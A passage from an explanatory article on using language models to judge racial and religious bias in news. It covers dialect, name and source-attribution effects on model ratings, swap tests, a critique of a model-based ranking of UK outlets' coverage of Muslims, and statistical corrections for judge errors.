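| Black name | Aggressive? | +0.012 | 18 of 19 |
| AAVE | Professional tone? | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| AAVE | Educated speaker? | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| AAVE | Hireable? | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| AAVE | Angry? | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
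| AAVE | Toxic? | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

Names mostly had small effects. A gap of +0.012 means 12 more "yes" answers per 1,000 texts, and only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons between names were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the gaps often went in the same direction across models and followed familiar stereotypes. The true gaps may be slightly larger than those measured, because Törnberg's automatic selection put Arlene, Alain and Rajesh on the list of Arab names.

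The effects of dialect were much larger. On average, switching to AAVE cut the share of texts with a "professional tone" by 77 percentage points. This is the largest gap in the table but not the best evidence of prejudice, since some models may have treated "professional" as meaning "in standard English". The toxicity gap is smaller but harder to excuse, because the two versions of each message contained the same complaint. Llama 4 Maverick, which had some of the most disturbing results, linked 22% of the AAVE introductions with prison but none of the standard versions.

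All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but rated people who wrote in AAVE as less hireable than people who wrote in standard English. Törnberg suggests that developers trained models not to rate job applicants lower for having Black-sounding names, the best-known form of discrimination, and overcorrected. A test that only swapped names in job applications would have missed the prejudice against AAVE.

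These questions were about people and messages, so the effect on scores for racial bias in news is inferred. Dialect appears in news mostly in quotations, and a judge might interpret a Black witness's words as hostile and give the paragraph a worse score. A minority name might also make the judge more likely to find bias. Either error would produce extra flags in stories about Black people, but a judge with the same stereotype as the text could miss it, which would produce fewer. Only a test with the actual rubric can show which effect is stronger.

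### Why a small human check would miss this

Researchers usually compare the judge with people on a few hundred texts. Suppose 20 of 200 checked paragraphs quote someone speaking AAVE, and the judge's rate of wrongly flagging them is 9 percentage points higher than it would be if the quotes were in standard English. That is about two extra errors, which lower the exact-match rate by one percentage point. A drop that small would be easy to miss, and the exact-match rate wouldn't show that both errors involved Black speakers.

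Splitting the results by group helps only if the sample is large enough. If a judge flags 10% of texts in one group and 19.1% in the other, researchers need about 230 texts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of 1.2 percentage points, like the one for aggression, they need about 10,000 per group. Yet in an archive with 100,000 paragraphs about each group, that small gap would produce 1,200 extra flags.

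Human labels may reflect the same stereotypes as the judge's scores. If both are biased against a dialect, they can agree closely and make the judge look reliable. Changing only the name or dialect in a text and comparing the judge's scores for the two versions avoids this problem because it needs no human labels.

### The named source

The name of a source can change a model's rating even when the text stays the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) rate 4,800 statements that the same models had written on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement once without a source and once with each of nine invented or real attributions, such as "a person from China" or another language model, for 192,000 ratings in total.

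In an earlier version of the paper, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, the models' average agreement with the statements was usually above 90% when no source was given. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's average fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person.

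DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a text supporting public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the text was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale argue that the models rate a text by whether it fits the view expected of someone of that nationality. DeepSeek seems to have judged whether the speaker was typical instead of judging the argument. Germani and Spitale see this as a shortcut rather than hostility towards Chinese people, though a Chinese writer would get the low rating in either case.

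The study measured agreement with opinions, not bias in news, but an outlet's name could have a similar effect. If Fox News and CNN print the same agency report, a judge given the outlet's name may score the outlet's reputation instead of the report's wording. AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, recommends hiding the source or running the text with and without it. Hiding the source of a news story means removing the outlet's name, the byline and the web address, and replacing phrases such as "told Fox News". The story must still identify the people it quotes, because judging it requires knowing who said what.

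### How to run a swap test

A swap test scores the same text twice with only the group, name or source changed. Suppose a newspaper prints this invented sentence: "Police stopped Jamal Carter, 24, for the third time in a week after neighbours called him a troublemaker." Researchers could compare these versions:

| Version | Change | What a different score would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | |
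| B | Jamal becomes Darnell, another name associated with Black Americans | Chance, or a reaction to one particular name |
| C | Jamal becomes Connor, a name associated with white Americans | A reaction to the group, if A and B score the same |
| D | "Source: CNN" above the sentence | A reaction to the outlet |
| E | "Source: Fox News" above the sentence | A reaction to the outlet, especially if D and E differ |

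One sentence can't settle much, so the full procedure uses several hundred paragraphs:

1. Choose paragraphs from the archive about people who are not famous. Replacing a president's name would make the text false.
2. Write the versions, using many different names for each group. Change every mention of the name and nothing else, then have a person check that the text still makes sense.
3. Send each version to the judge separately, with the same rubric and settings, so that it cannot compare them.
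4. Count the changes in each direction. An average can hide them, because ten scores that rise and ten that fall cancel out.
5. Compare the result with the change between two names from the same group, such as Jamal and Darnell.

Suppose that in 500 paragraphs the judge flags 25 only with the Black-associated name and 10 only with the white-associated name. If the name made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time. Swapping names within the same group changes 23 scores, 12 in one direction and 11 in the other. Scores therefore change even when the group stays the same, but only the swap between groups shifts them mostly in one direction. The net effect is 15 more flags with the Black-associated name, or 3% of the paragraphs.

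Even a clear result doesn't prove that the judge is prejudiced, because changing the group can change what the sentence truthfully implies. Suppose police in Jamal's city stop Black drivers five times as often as white drivers. Stopping Jamal three times in a week might then be racial profiling, and a report that gives only the neighbours' complaint leaves out something important. The same report about Connor has no such gap, so a judge could be right to give Jamal's version a 1 and Connor's a 0.

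People therefore need to read the pairs whose scores changed. The two versions in a pair should go to different readers, because someone who sees both will guess the purpose of the test and may try to be consistent. If the readers' scores change in the same way as the judge's, the versions may really differ in meaning, or the judge's scores may reflect the same prejudice as the readers'. If only the judge's scores change, the name itself is the more likely cause.

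## What happens when the scores are added up to rank newspapers?

A campaign group that wants to show which newspapers treat Muslims unfairly needs totals as well as individual scores. Adding up thousands of scores lets some errors cancel out, but not those that mostly go in one direction. Errors that are more common for one newspaper than for another can change the ranking.

The Centre for Media Monitoring's *State of British Media 2025* (2026) ranks 30 outlets by their coverage of Muslims and Islam, so it concerns religion more than race. The Centre, which the Muslim Council of Britain set up in 2018, used Google's Gemini 2.5 models to judge 40,913 online articles from 2025. It found the articles by searching for words such as "Muslim", "mosque", "halal" and "headscarf", and it acknowledges that some mention Islam only in passing.

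### The five indicators

The models read each article as a whole and answered yes or no for each of five indicators.

| Indicator | Articles with a "yes" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Associates Muslims or Islam with something negative | 28,455 | 69.5% |
| Leaves out context or a Muslim perspective | 18,183 | 44.4% |
| Generalises about Muslims | 6,980 | 17.1% |
| Misrepresents Muslims or their beliefs | 5,371 | 13.1% |
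| Has a misleading or problematic headline | 429 | 1.0% |

An article with no "yes" answers was rated Not Biased (9,271 articles), one with a single "yes" Inconclusive (13,028), one with two or three Biased (16,570), and one with four or five Very Biased (2,044). The Biased and Very Biased articles total 18,614, or 45.5% of all articles, which the Centre's summary rounds up to "nearly 50%". Middle East Eye's *Half of UK news articles about Muslims are biased, landmark study finds* reported that almost half the articles had a "high degree of bias", but the Centre's phrase was "varying degrees of bias", and only 5% of the articles were rated Very Biased.

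Even the label "Very Biased" is misleading. The Centre describes this group as the most severe, but says in its limitations section that the study did not assess how severe the bias in an article was. An article gets the label when the models find at least four kinds of fault in it, and a slightly careless generalisation counts as much as a vicious one.

### How two indicators produce most of the total

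The Centre for Media Monitoring doesn't publish how often the indicators occurred together, but its totals are enough to calculate a minimum for the two most common ones:

1. Negative association and missing context received 28,455 + 18,183 = 46,638 "yes" answers.
2. At most 13,028 of these belong to Inconclusive articles, which have one each.
3. At least 33,610 therefore belong to the 18,614 articles rated Biased or Very Biased.
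4. An article can have at most two of these answers, so at least 33,610 − 18,614 = 14,996 articles have both.

At least 81% of the articles in the headline figure therefore combine negative association with missing context. The other three indicators received only 12,780 "yes" answers. At least 4,088 of those went to Very Biased articles, which need at least two each. This leaves at most 8,692 for the 16,570 Biased articles, so at least 7,878 Biased articles got that rating for negative association and missing context alone.

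The Centre says that negative stories about Muslims are not inherently biased. But an accurate report of a terrorism trial can still get a "yes" for negative association, and needs only one more "yes" to be rated Biased. If negative association didn't count towards the total, those 7,878 articles would become Inconclusive, and the headline figure would fall from 45.5% to 26% or less.

Much then depends on what counts as missing context. In one of the Centre's examples, *The Telegraph* reported poor inspection results at halal slaughterhouses that don't stun animals, but left out that about 88% of halal chicken in England and Wales was stunned before slaughter, which could change a reader's view of halal meat. The Centre also criticises a Sky News report on a grooming case for not explicitly challenging the belief that such crimes are uniquely Muslim. That standard is much more demanding,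 because almost any crime report leaves some public misconception uncorrected. The Centre acknowledges that omissions can range from minor to fundamental, but they all get the same "yes".

### How the Centre checked the models

Subject experts rated a random selection of items for each indicator, and the Centre for Media Monitoring compared their ratings with the models'. The models passed if their accuracy was more than 1.25 times that of guessing "yes" or "no" at random in the observed proportions. If *p* is the share of "yes" answers, such guessing is right *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time. The following pass marks are calculated from the shares in the full set of articles.

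| Indicator | Accuracy of guessing | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative association | 58% | 72% |
| Missing context | 51% | 63% |
| Generalisation | 72% | 90% |
| Misrepresentation | 77% | 96% |
| Headline | 98% | 122% |

The Centre reports that every test passed, even though no model can be right 122% of the time. A model could pass a headline test only if at least 11% of the headlines in the sample were problematic, more than ten times the share in the full set. The sample is therefore very unlikely to have been a random draw from these articles, unless the Centre tested headlines in some other way. It may have used articles from earlier years, since it mentions a separate, less formal check on some of the 2025 results.

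Agreement between the models and the experts ranged from 90% to 100% and averaged 95%. The Centre doesn't publish the sample sizes, Cohen's kappa or separate results for each indicator. It also doesn't say whether the experts saw the models' answers first. When faults are rare, 95% agreement is weak evidence that the models' flags are correct. If the models wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable headlines, they would raise about 400 false alarms, nearly as many as the 429 headlines they flagged.

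Errors also accumulate over five questions. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five answers are right for only 77% of articles (0.95⁵). One wrong answer can change an article's score from Inconclusive to Biased, or the reverse.

### What the ranking can support

The table shows the results for eight of the outlets.

| Outlet | Articles | Negative association | Missing context | Biased or Very Biased | Very Biased |
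| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Spectator | 642 | 93% | 62% | 74.9% | 26.3% |
| The Economist | 123 | 90% | 77% | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| GB News | 1,446 | 85% | 64% | 68.4% | 15.6% |
| The Telegraph | 3,170 | 84% | 65% | 67.1% | 12.3% |
| Daily Mail | 4,812 | 73% | 53% | 53.4% | 7.1% |
| The Guardian | 3,110 | 66% | 51% | 44.3% | 1.2% |
| BBC | 3,244 | 49% | 28% | 26.9% | 0.9% |
| Mirror | 1,240 | 59% | 21% | 24.8% | 1.7% |

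The gap between *The Spectator* and the BBC is too wide for random errors to explain. The middle of the ranking is much less reliable. The news agency AFP, *The Guardian*, Sky News and *The Morning Star* rank consecutively, with combined rates between 43.6% and 44.5%, so their order means almost nothing.

Even a real gap between outlets can have several causes. The Centre for Media Monitoring attributes the differences to "deliberate editorial decisions", but the outlets publish different kinds of articles. *The Spectator* and *The Economist*, which have the highest combined rates, are both weekly magazines. The left-leaning *New Statesman*, also a magazine, comes seventh with 62.9%. Magazines carry a lot of comment and analysis, and a columnist who argues one side is likely to leave out context. *The Economist* is missing from the Centre's main chart of Very Biased coverage, although the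 Centre excluded only outlets with fewer than 100 articles.

Subject matter has a similar effect. The Centre found much less bias in articles about sport, entertainment and health than in those about politics or terrorism. Suppose two newspapers each have a bias rate of 60% in political stories and 10% in lifestyle stories. If politics makes up 90% of one newspaper's articles and 60% of the other's, their overall rates will be 55% and 40%, even though their rates for each subject are the same.

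Comparing articles of the same type on the same subject would remove this effect, but the Centre's subject counts contain errors. According to its appendix, *Christian Today UK* published 51 articles on conflict and terrorism but only 38 articles in total.

But format doesn't explain everything. *The Telegraph* and *The Guardian* are both national dailies with opinion pages, and the study includes about the same number of articles from each, but *The Telegraph*'s rate of Very Biased articles is ten times *The Guardian*'s. This is better evidence for the Centre's claim about right-wing newspapers than the comparison between a magazine and the BBC. It would be stronger if the Centre had reported hiding the outlets' names from the models.

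The Centre also ranks outlets by a weighted score, the number of flagged articles multiplied by the share flagged. This puts *The Telegraph* above *The Spectator* for Very Biased coverage. For negative coverage, it puts *The Guardian* above GB News, although GB News's share was 19 percentage points higher. The score is meant to reflect an outlet's influence, but it uses the number of articles instead of the number of readers. If a newspaper divided its articles evenly between two websites, each would get half the original score.

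### The dispute over the report

*Publishers hit back at report claiming it is ‘open season’ on Muslims* (Ponsford, 2026) quotes Michael Gove, editor of *The Spectator*, as saying that the Centre "exists to shut down open debate". GB News called the Centre's interpretations of bias subjective and its reports deeply flawed. Neither response quoted in the article addresses how the models rated particular stories.

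Outsiders would find that hard to check. The Centre told Press Gazette, which published Ponsford's article, that it couldn't supply a full list of the worst-rated articles because LLMs had done the research. This is a poor reason, because the Centre must have had a rating for every article to count the Very Biased ones at each outlet. Publishing those ratings with links would let editors dispute them one by one.

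Of the 642 *Spectator* articles touching on Islam, 597 (93%) were negative. Ponsford also mistakenly gives 597 as the total. The mistake comes from the Centre's own key findings, which make the same error with the *Daily Mail* and *The Telegraph*. The appendix has the correct totals, and the percentages are right.

The most detailed criticism of the Centre is *Bad Faith Actor* (Gilligan and Perry, 2025), a report for the think tank Policy Exchange. It predates the LLM study and mainly criticises the Centre's earlier work. Gilligan and Perry point out that the Centre had claimed almost one in ten articles misrepresented Muslims or misused Islamic terms, yet even by its highest count it had secured only 300 corrections from at least 55,500 items, or about 0.5%. The press regulator IPSO had ordered a correction in only one of the Centre's cases.

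These figures are weak evidence that coverage is fair, because they depend on how often the Centre complained, and a regulator can't order a correction merely because an article is one-sided. They do show that the rate of misrepresentation the Centre reports is far higher than the rate of errors newspapers have admitted.

Gilligan and Perry also argue that, under the Centre's criteria, a report on an Islamist attack can't count as unbiased if it mentions the attacker's faith or motive. This objection partly applies to the new method, because if such a report gets a "yes" for negative association, it can be rated Inconclusive at best, however fair it is.

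Neither side is neutral. Gilligan used to work for *The Telegraph*, one of the newspapers the Centre criticises most, and the Centre campaigns for changes in how the press covers Muslims.

The Centre's best evidence is individual articles, which readers can judge without trusting a model. GB News published an opinion piece headlined "Let me be impolite: Muslims are racist against Jews". GB News and *The Telegraph* both reported that most young French Muslims put Islamic law above French law, but the survey figure, 57% of those under 35, covered only family matters. *The Sun* removed the word "Muslim" from a headline about an "honour killing" after the Centre complained, according to Middle East Eye. Rizwana Hamid, the Centre's director, argues that repeatedly framing a community as a threat affects public attitudes and Muslims' everyday lives. That is a good reason to study totals as well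 as individual articles, but these totals may still be inaccurate.

### Why the Daily Beast came first

An outlet can also rank high because it reports on racism. Kuo and colleagues compared average bias scores per paragraph for American crime news from five publishers chosen to range from liberal to conservative: the Daily Beast, CNN, *Newsweek*, *The Washington Times* and Fox News. The Daily Beast, a liberal site, had the highest average, followed by *Newsweek*. The differences between the Daily Beast and the other four were statistically significant, as were those between *Newsweek* and the remaining three. None of the publishers showed a significant trend over the decade.

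With 552,883 paragraphs, even tiny differences can easily reach statistical significance. The tests also appear to treat every paragraph as independent, although paragraphs from the same article share a subject and a writer.

The larger problem is that Kuo and colleagues count quoted racism as biased language, so a publisher's score depends partly on which events it covers. Suppose the judge flags 4% of one outlet's paragraphs, and three-quarters of those flagged quote racist remarks to report them. It flags 2.5% of another outlet's paragraphs, but only a fifth of those are quotations. The first outlet ranks worse, yet its own wording is biased in 1% of its paragraphs, compared with 2% for the second.

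The results by state and year fit this explanation. Besides the rises during the Ferguson and George Floyd protests, Kuo and colleagues found spikes in Louisiana during the 2016 Baton Rouge protests and in Minnesota after police killed Daunte Wright in 2021. National outlets write little about these states in ordinary years, so coverage of a single protest can dominate a state's figures. The spikes may therefore reflect the events that reporters came to cover more than how fairly they wrote.

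This doesn't prove that the Daily Beast's own language was fair. A liberal outlet can stereotype people too, and reporters may become careless when covering unrest. Researchers could largely settle the question by checking a few hundred flagged paragraphs from each publisher to see whether the words are the outlet's own or someone else's.

### When half the flags are wrong

Racial bias is rare in most news, so even an accurate judge can produce about as many false alarms as correct flags. This would happen, for example, if 2% of an archive's paragraphs were biased and the judge flagged 75% of the biased paragraphs and 1.5% of the clean ones.

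| | Biased | Clean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags | 1,500 | 1,470 | 2,970 |
| Judge passes | 500 | 96,530 | 97,030 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 3% of the archive, and half of its flags are wrong. In a validation sample with a higher share of biased paragraphs, such as 14%, the same judge would be right in 89% of its flags.

Researchers can estimate the true share of biased paragraphs if they know the judge's error rates. Let *q* be the share of all paragraphs that the judge flags, *s* the share of biased paragraphs it catches and *f* the share of clean paragraphs it wrongly flags. The true share *p* is then:

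*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0297 − 0.015) / (0.75 − 0.015) = 0.02

In the crime-news archive, the judge flagged about 2% of paragraphs. If it had the error rates in this illustration, the true share would be 0.7%, and about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Kuo and colleagues don't publish its real error rates.

The formula is very sensitive to *f*. If researchers found 15 false alarms in 1,000 clean paragraphs, the 95% margin of error on *f* would be about ±0.75 percentage points. The estimate of 2% could then range from 1% to 3%, even if they knew *s* exactly.

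A ranking can be wrong when *f* differs between outlets. In this second illustration, Outlet E covers many protests and often quotes racist remarks, so the judge wrongly flags more of its clean paragraphs.

| | Truly biased | Biased paragraphs caught | Clean paragraphs wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlet E | 2% | 75% | 2.5% | 3.95% |
| Outlet F | 3% | 75% | 1.0% | 3.22% |

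Outlet F is more biased, but Outlet E ranks worse. The formula can't fix this if it uses the same average error rates for both outlets, because the outlet with more flags always gets the higher estimate. Researchers need to measure error rates separately for each outlet.

### Correcting the totals with human labels

A more direct method is to have people label a random sample from each outlet, then correct the total using the differences between their labels and the judge's. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many machine labels with a few human ones, is based on this idea.

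Suppose people read 2,000 random paragraphs from Outlet E and find that 1.8% are biased. The judge flagged 3.5% of the same paragraphs, which is 1.7 percentage points too many. It flagged 3.95% of the whole archive, so subtracting 1.7 points gives a corrected estimate of 2.25%. This correction doesn't require researchers to know *s* or *f*, and it works even if the judge makes unusual mistakes with this outlet.

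But the full correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. With the error rates in the illustration, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.75 percentage points, compared with ±0.61 without the judge. The judge makes so many mistakes on clean paragraphs that its scores add more noise than information. Later versions of the method solve this by giving the judge's scores less weight. Here, a weight of about 0.37 is best and reduces the margin to ±0.52. The judge is then worth about 740 extra human labels, which is useful but far from enough to replace the 2,000 human labels.

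*Design-based supervised learning* lets researchers choose which paragraphs people are more likely to read, as long as they record the probability of selecting each one. Suppose Outlet E published 100,000 paragraphs, of which the judge flagged 3,950. People read one in five of the flagged paragraphs and one in 80 of the others, about 2,000 in all. They find 490 false alarms and six missed cases. Each false alarm stands for five, and each missed case stands for 80:

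3,950 − (490 × 5) + (6 × 80) = 1,980 biased paragraphs, or 1.98%

The margin of error is now about ±0.4 percentage points, with almost the same amount of reading. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed cases, since finding one more or one fewer missed case changes the total by 80. Researchers can use the same corrections to study how bias varies by year or subject.

Both methods correct the judge towards the human labels, so they can't show whether those labels are fair. If the experts treat every negative story as a fault, the corrected total will reflect that. The work also grows with the number of outlets. For example, 2,000 paragraphs from each of 30 outlets would make 60,000 in total.

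An easier check is whether the ranking stays the same when the model or prompt changes. Reiter and colleagues found that such choices could change the share of tweets labelled as offensive by more than ten percentage points. A shift that affects all newspapers equally would leave their order unchanged, so researchers should report how often each pair of outlets changes places. Kuo and colleagues had scores from six models and could have checked whether the Daily Beast came first with all of them.

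### Measuring coverage without a bias score

The Media Bias Detector, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, compares publishers without giving them bias scores. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a bias score requires agreement on what unbiased coverage looks like, which usually doesn't exist. The project instead measures narrower properties, such as an article's subject, its tone and whether it leans towards the Democrats or the Republicans. It doesn't measure racial bias, but its design is relevant to anyone who wants to rank newspapers.

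The system records each publisher's homepage five times a day and labels the 20 most prominent articles, mainly with GPT-4o. The model isn't told which publisher an article came from. It writes a short analysis before scoring tone and political lean from −5 to 5. The published results cover more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers in 2024, and the project has since expanded to 21 publishers.

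Trained annotators check a random sample of the labels every day. These checks can reveal errors that appear when the news changes, which a single test before the study would miss. In a separate test, three PhD students in communication rated 50 articles for political lean and tone. Their scores for lean had an average correlation of 0.76 with one another and 0.80 with the model's. For tone, the average correlations were 0.77 and 0.79.

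These results are good, but Haider and colleagues chose the 50 articles to cover the whole range of scores evenly. Correlations are usually higher in a sample like this than in ordinary news, where more articles have similar scores. A correlation also can't show whether the model's scores are consistently too high or too low.

When a yes/no label marks a rare fault, errors don't cancel out in the totals, because the judge has far more chances to flag a clean paragraph than to miss a biased one. In the first illustration, 1,470 false alarms and 500 misses produce 970 more flags than there are biased paragraphs in a set of 100,000. In an archive ten times as large, the surplus would be 9,700. Haider and colleagues expect random labelling errors to matter less in totals over hundreds or thousands of articles, which is reasonable for a scale with errors in both directions, such as political lean.

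They are also more careful in interpreting their comparisons. *The Wall Street Journal* was the most neutral of the ten publishers, but they suggest this is partly because it publishes a lot of business news, which is less partisan. They add that the result depends on which other publishers are in the sample. The Centre for Media Monitoring's ranking may also partly reflect the subjects each publication covers.

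The Detector also gives some context for the Centre's finding that 70% of articles about Muslims were negative. Most of the American news that Haider and colleagues analysed had negative elements, especially political news. The two studies define negativity differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. To show that Muslims get worse coverage than other groups, the Centre would have to ask the same questions about articles on Christians, Jews or Hindus.

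Some of the Centre's questions could also be narrower. The Detector extracts each direct quotation with the speaker's name, occupation and affiliation. A similar tool could count how many articles about a mosque quote someone who worships there. That count would be much easier to check than a judgement that an article lacks a Muslim perspective, but it would not distinguish a one-line quotation from a long interview.
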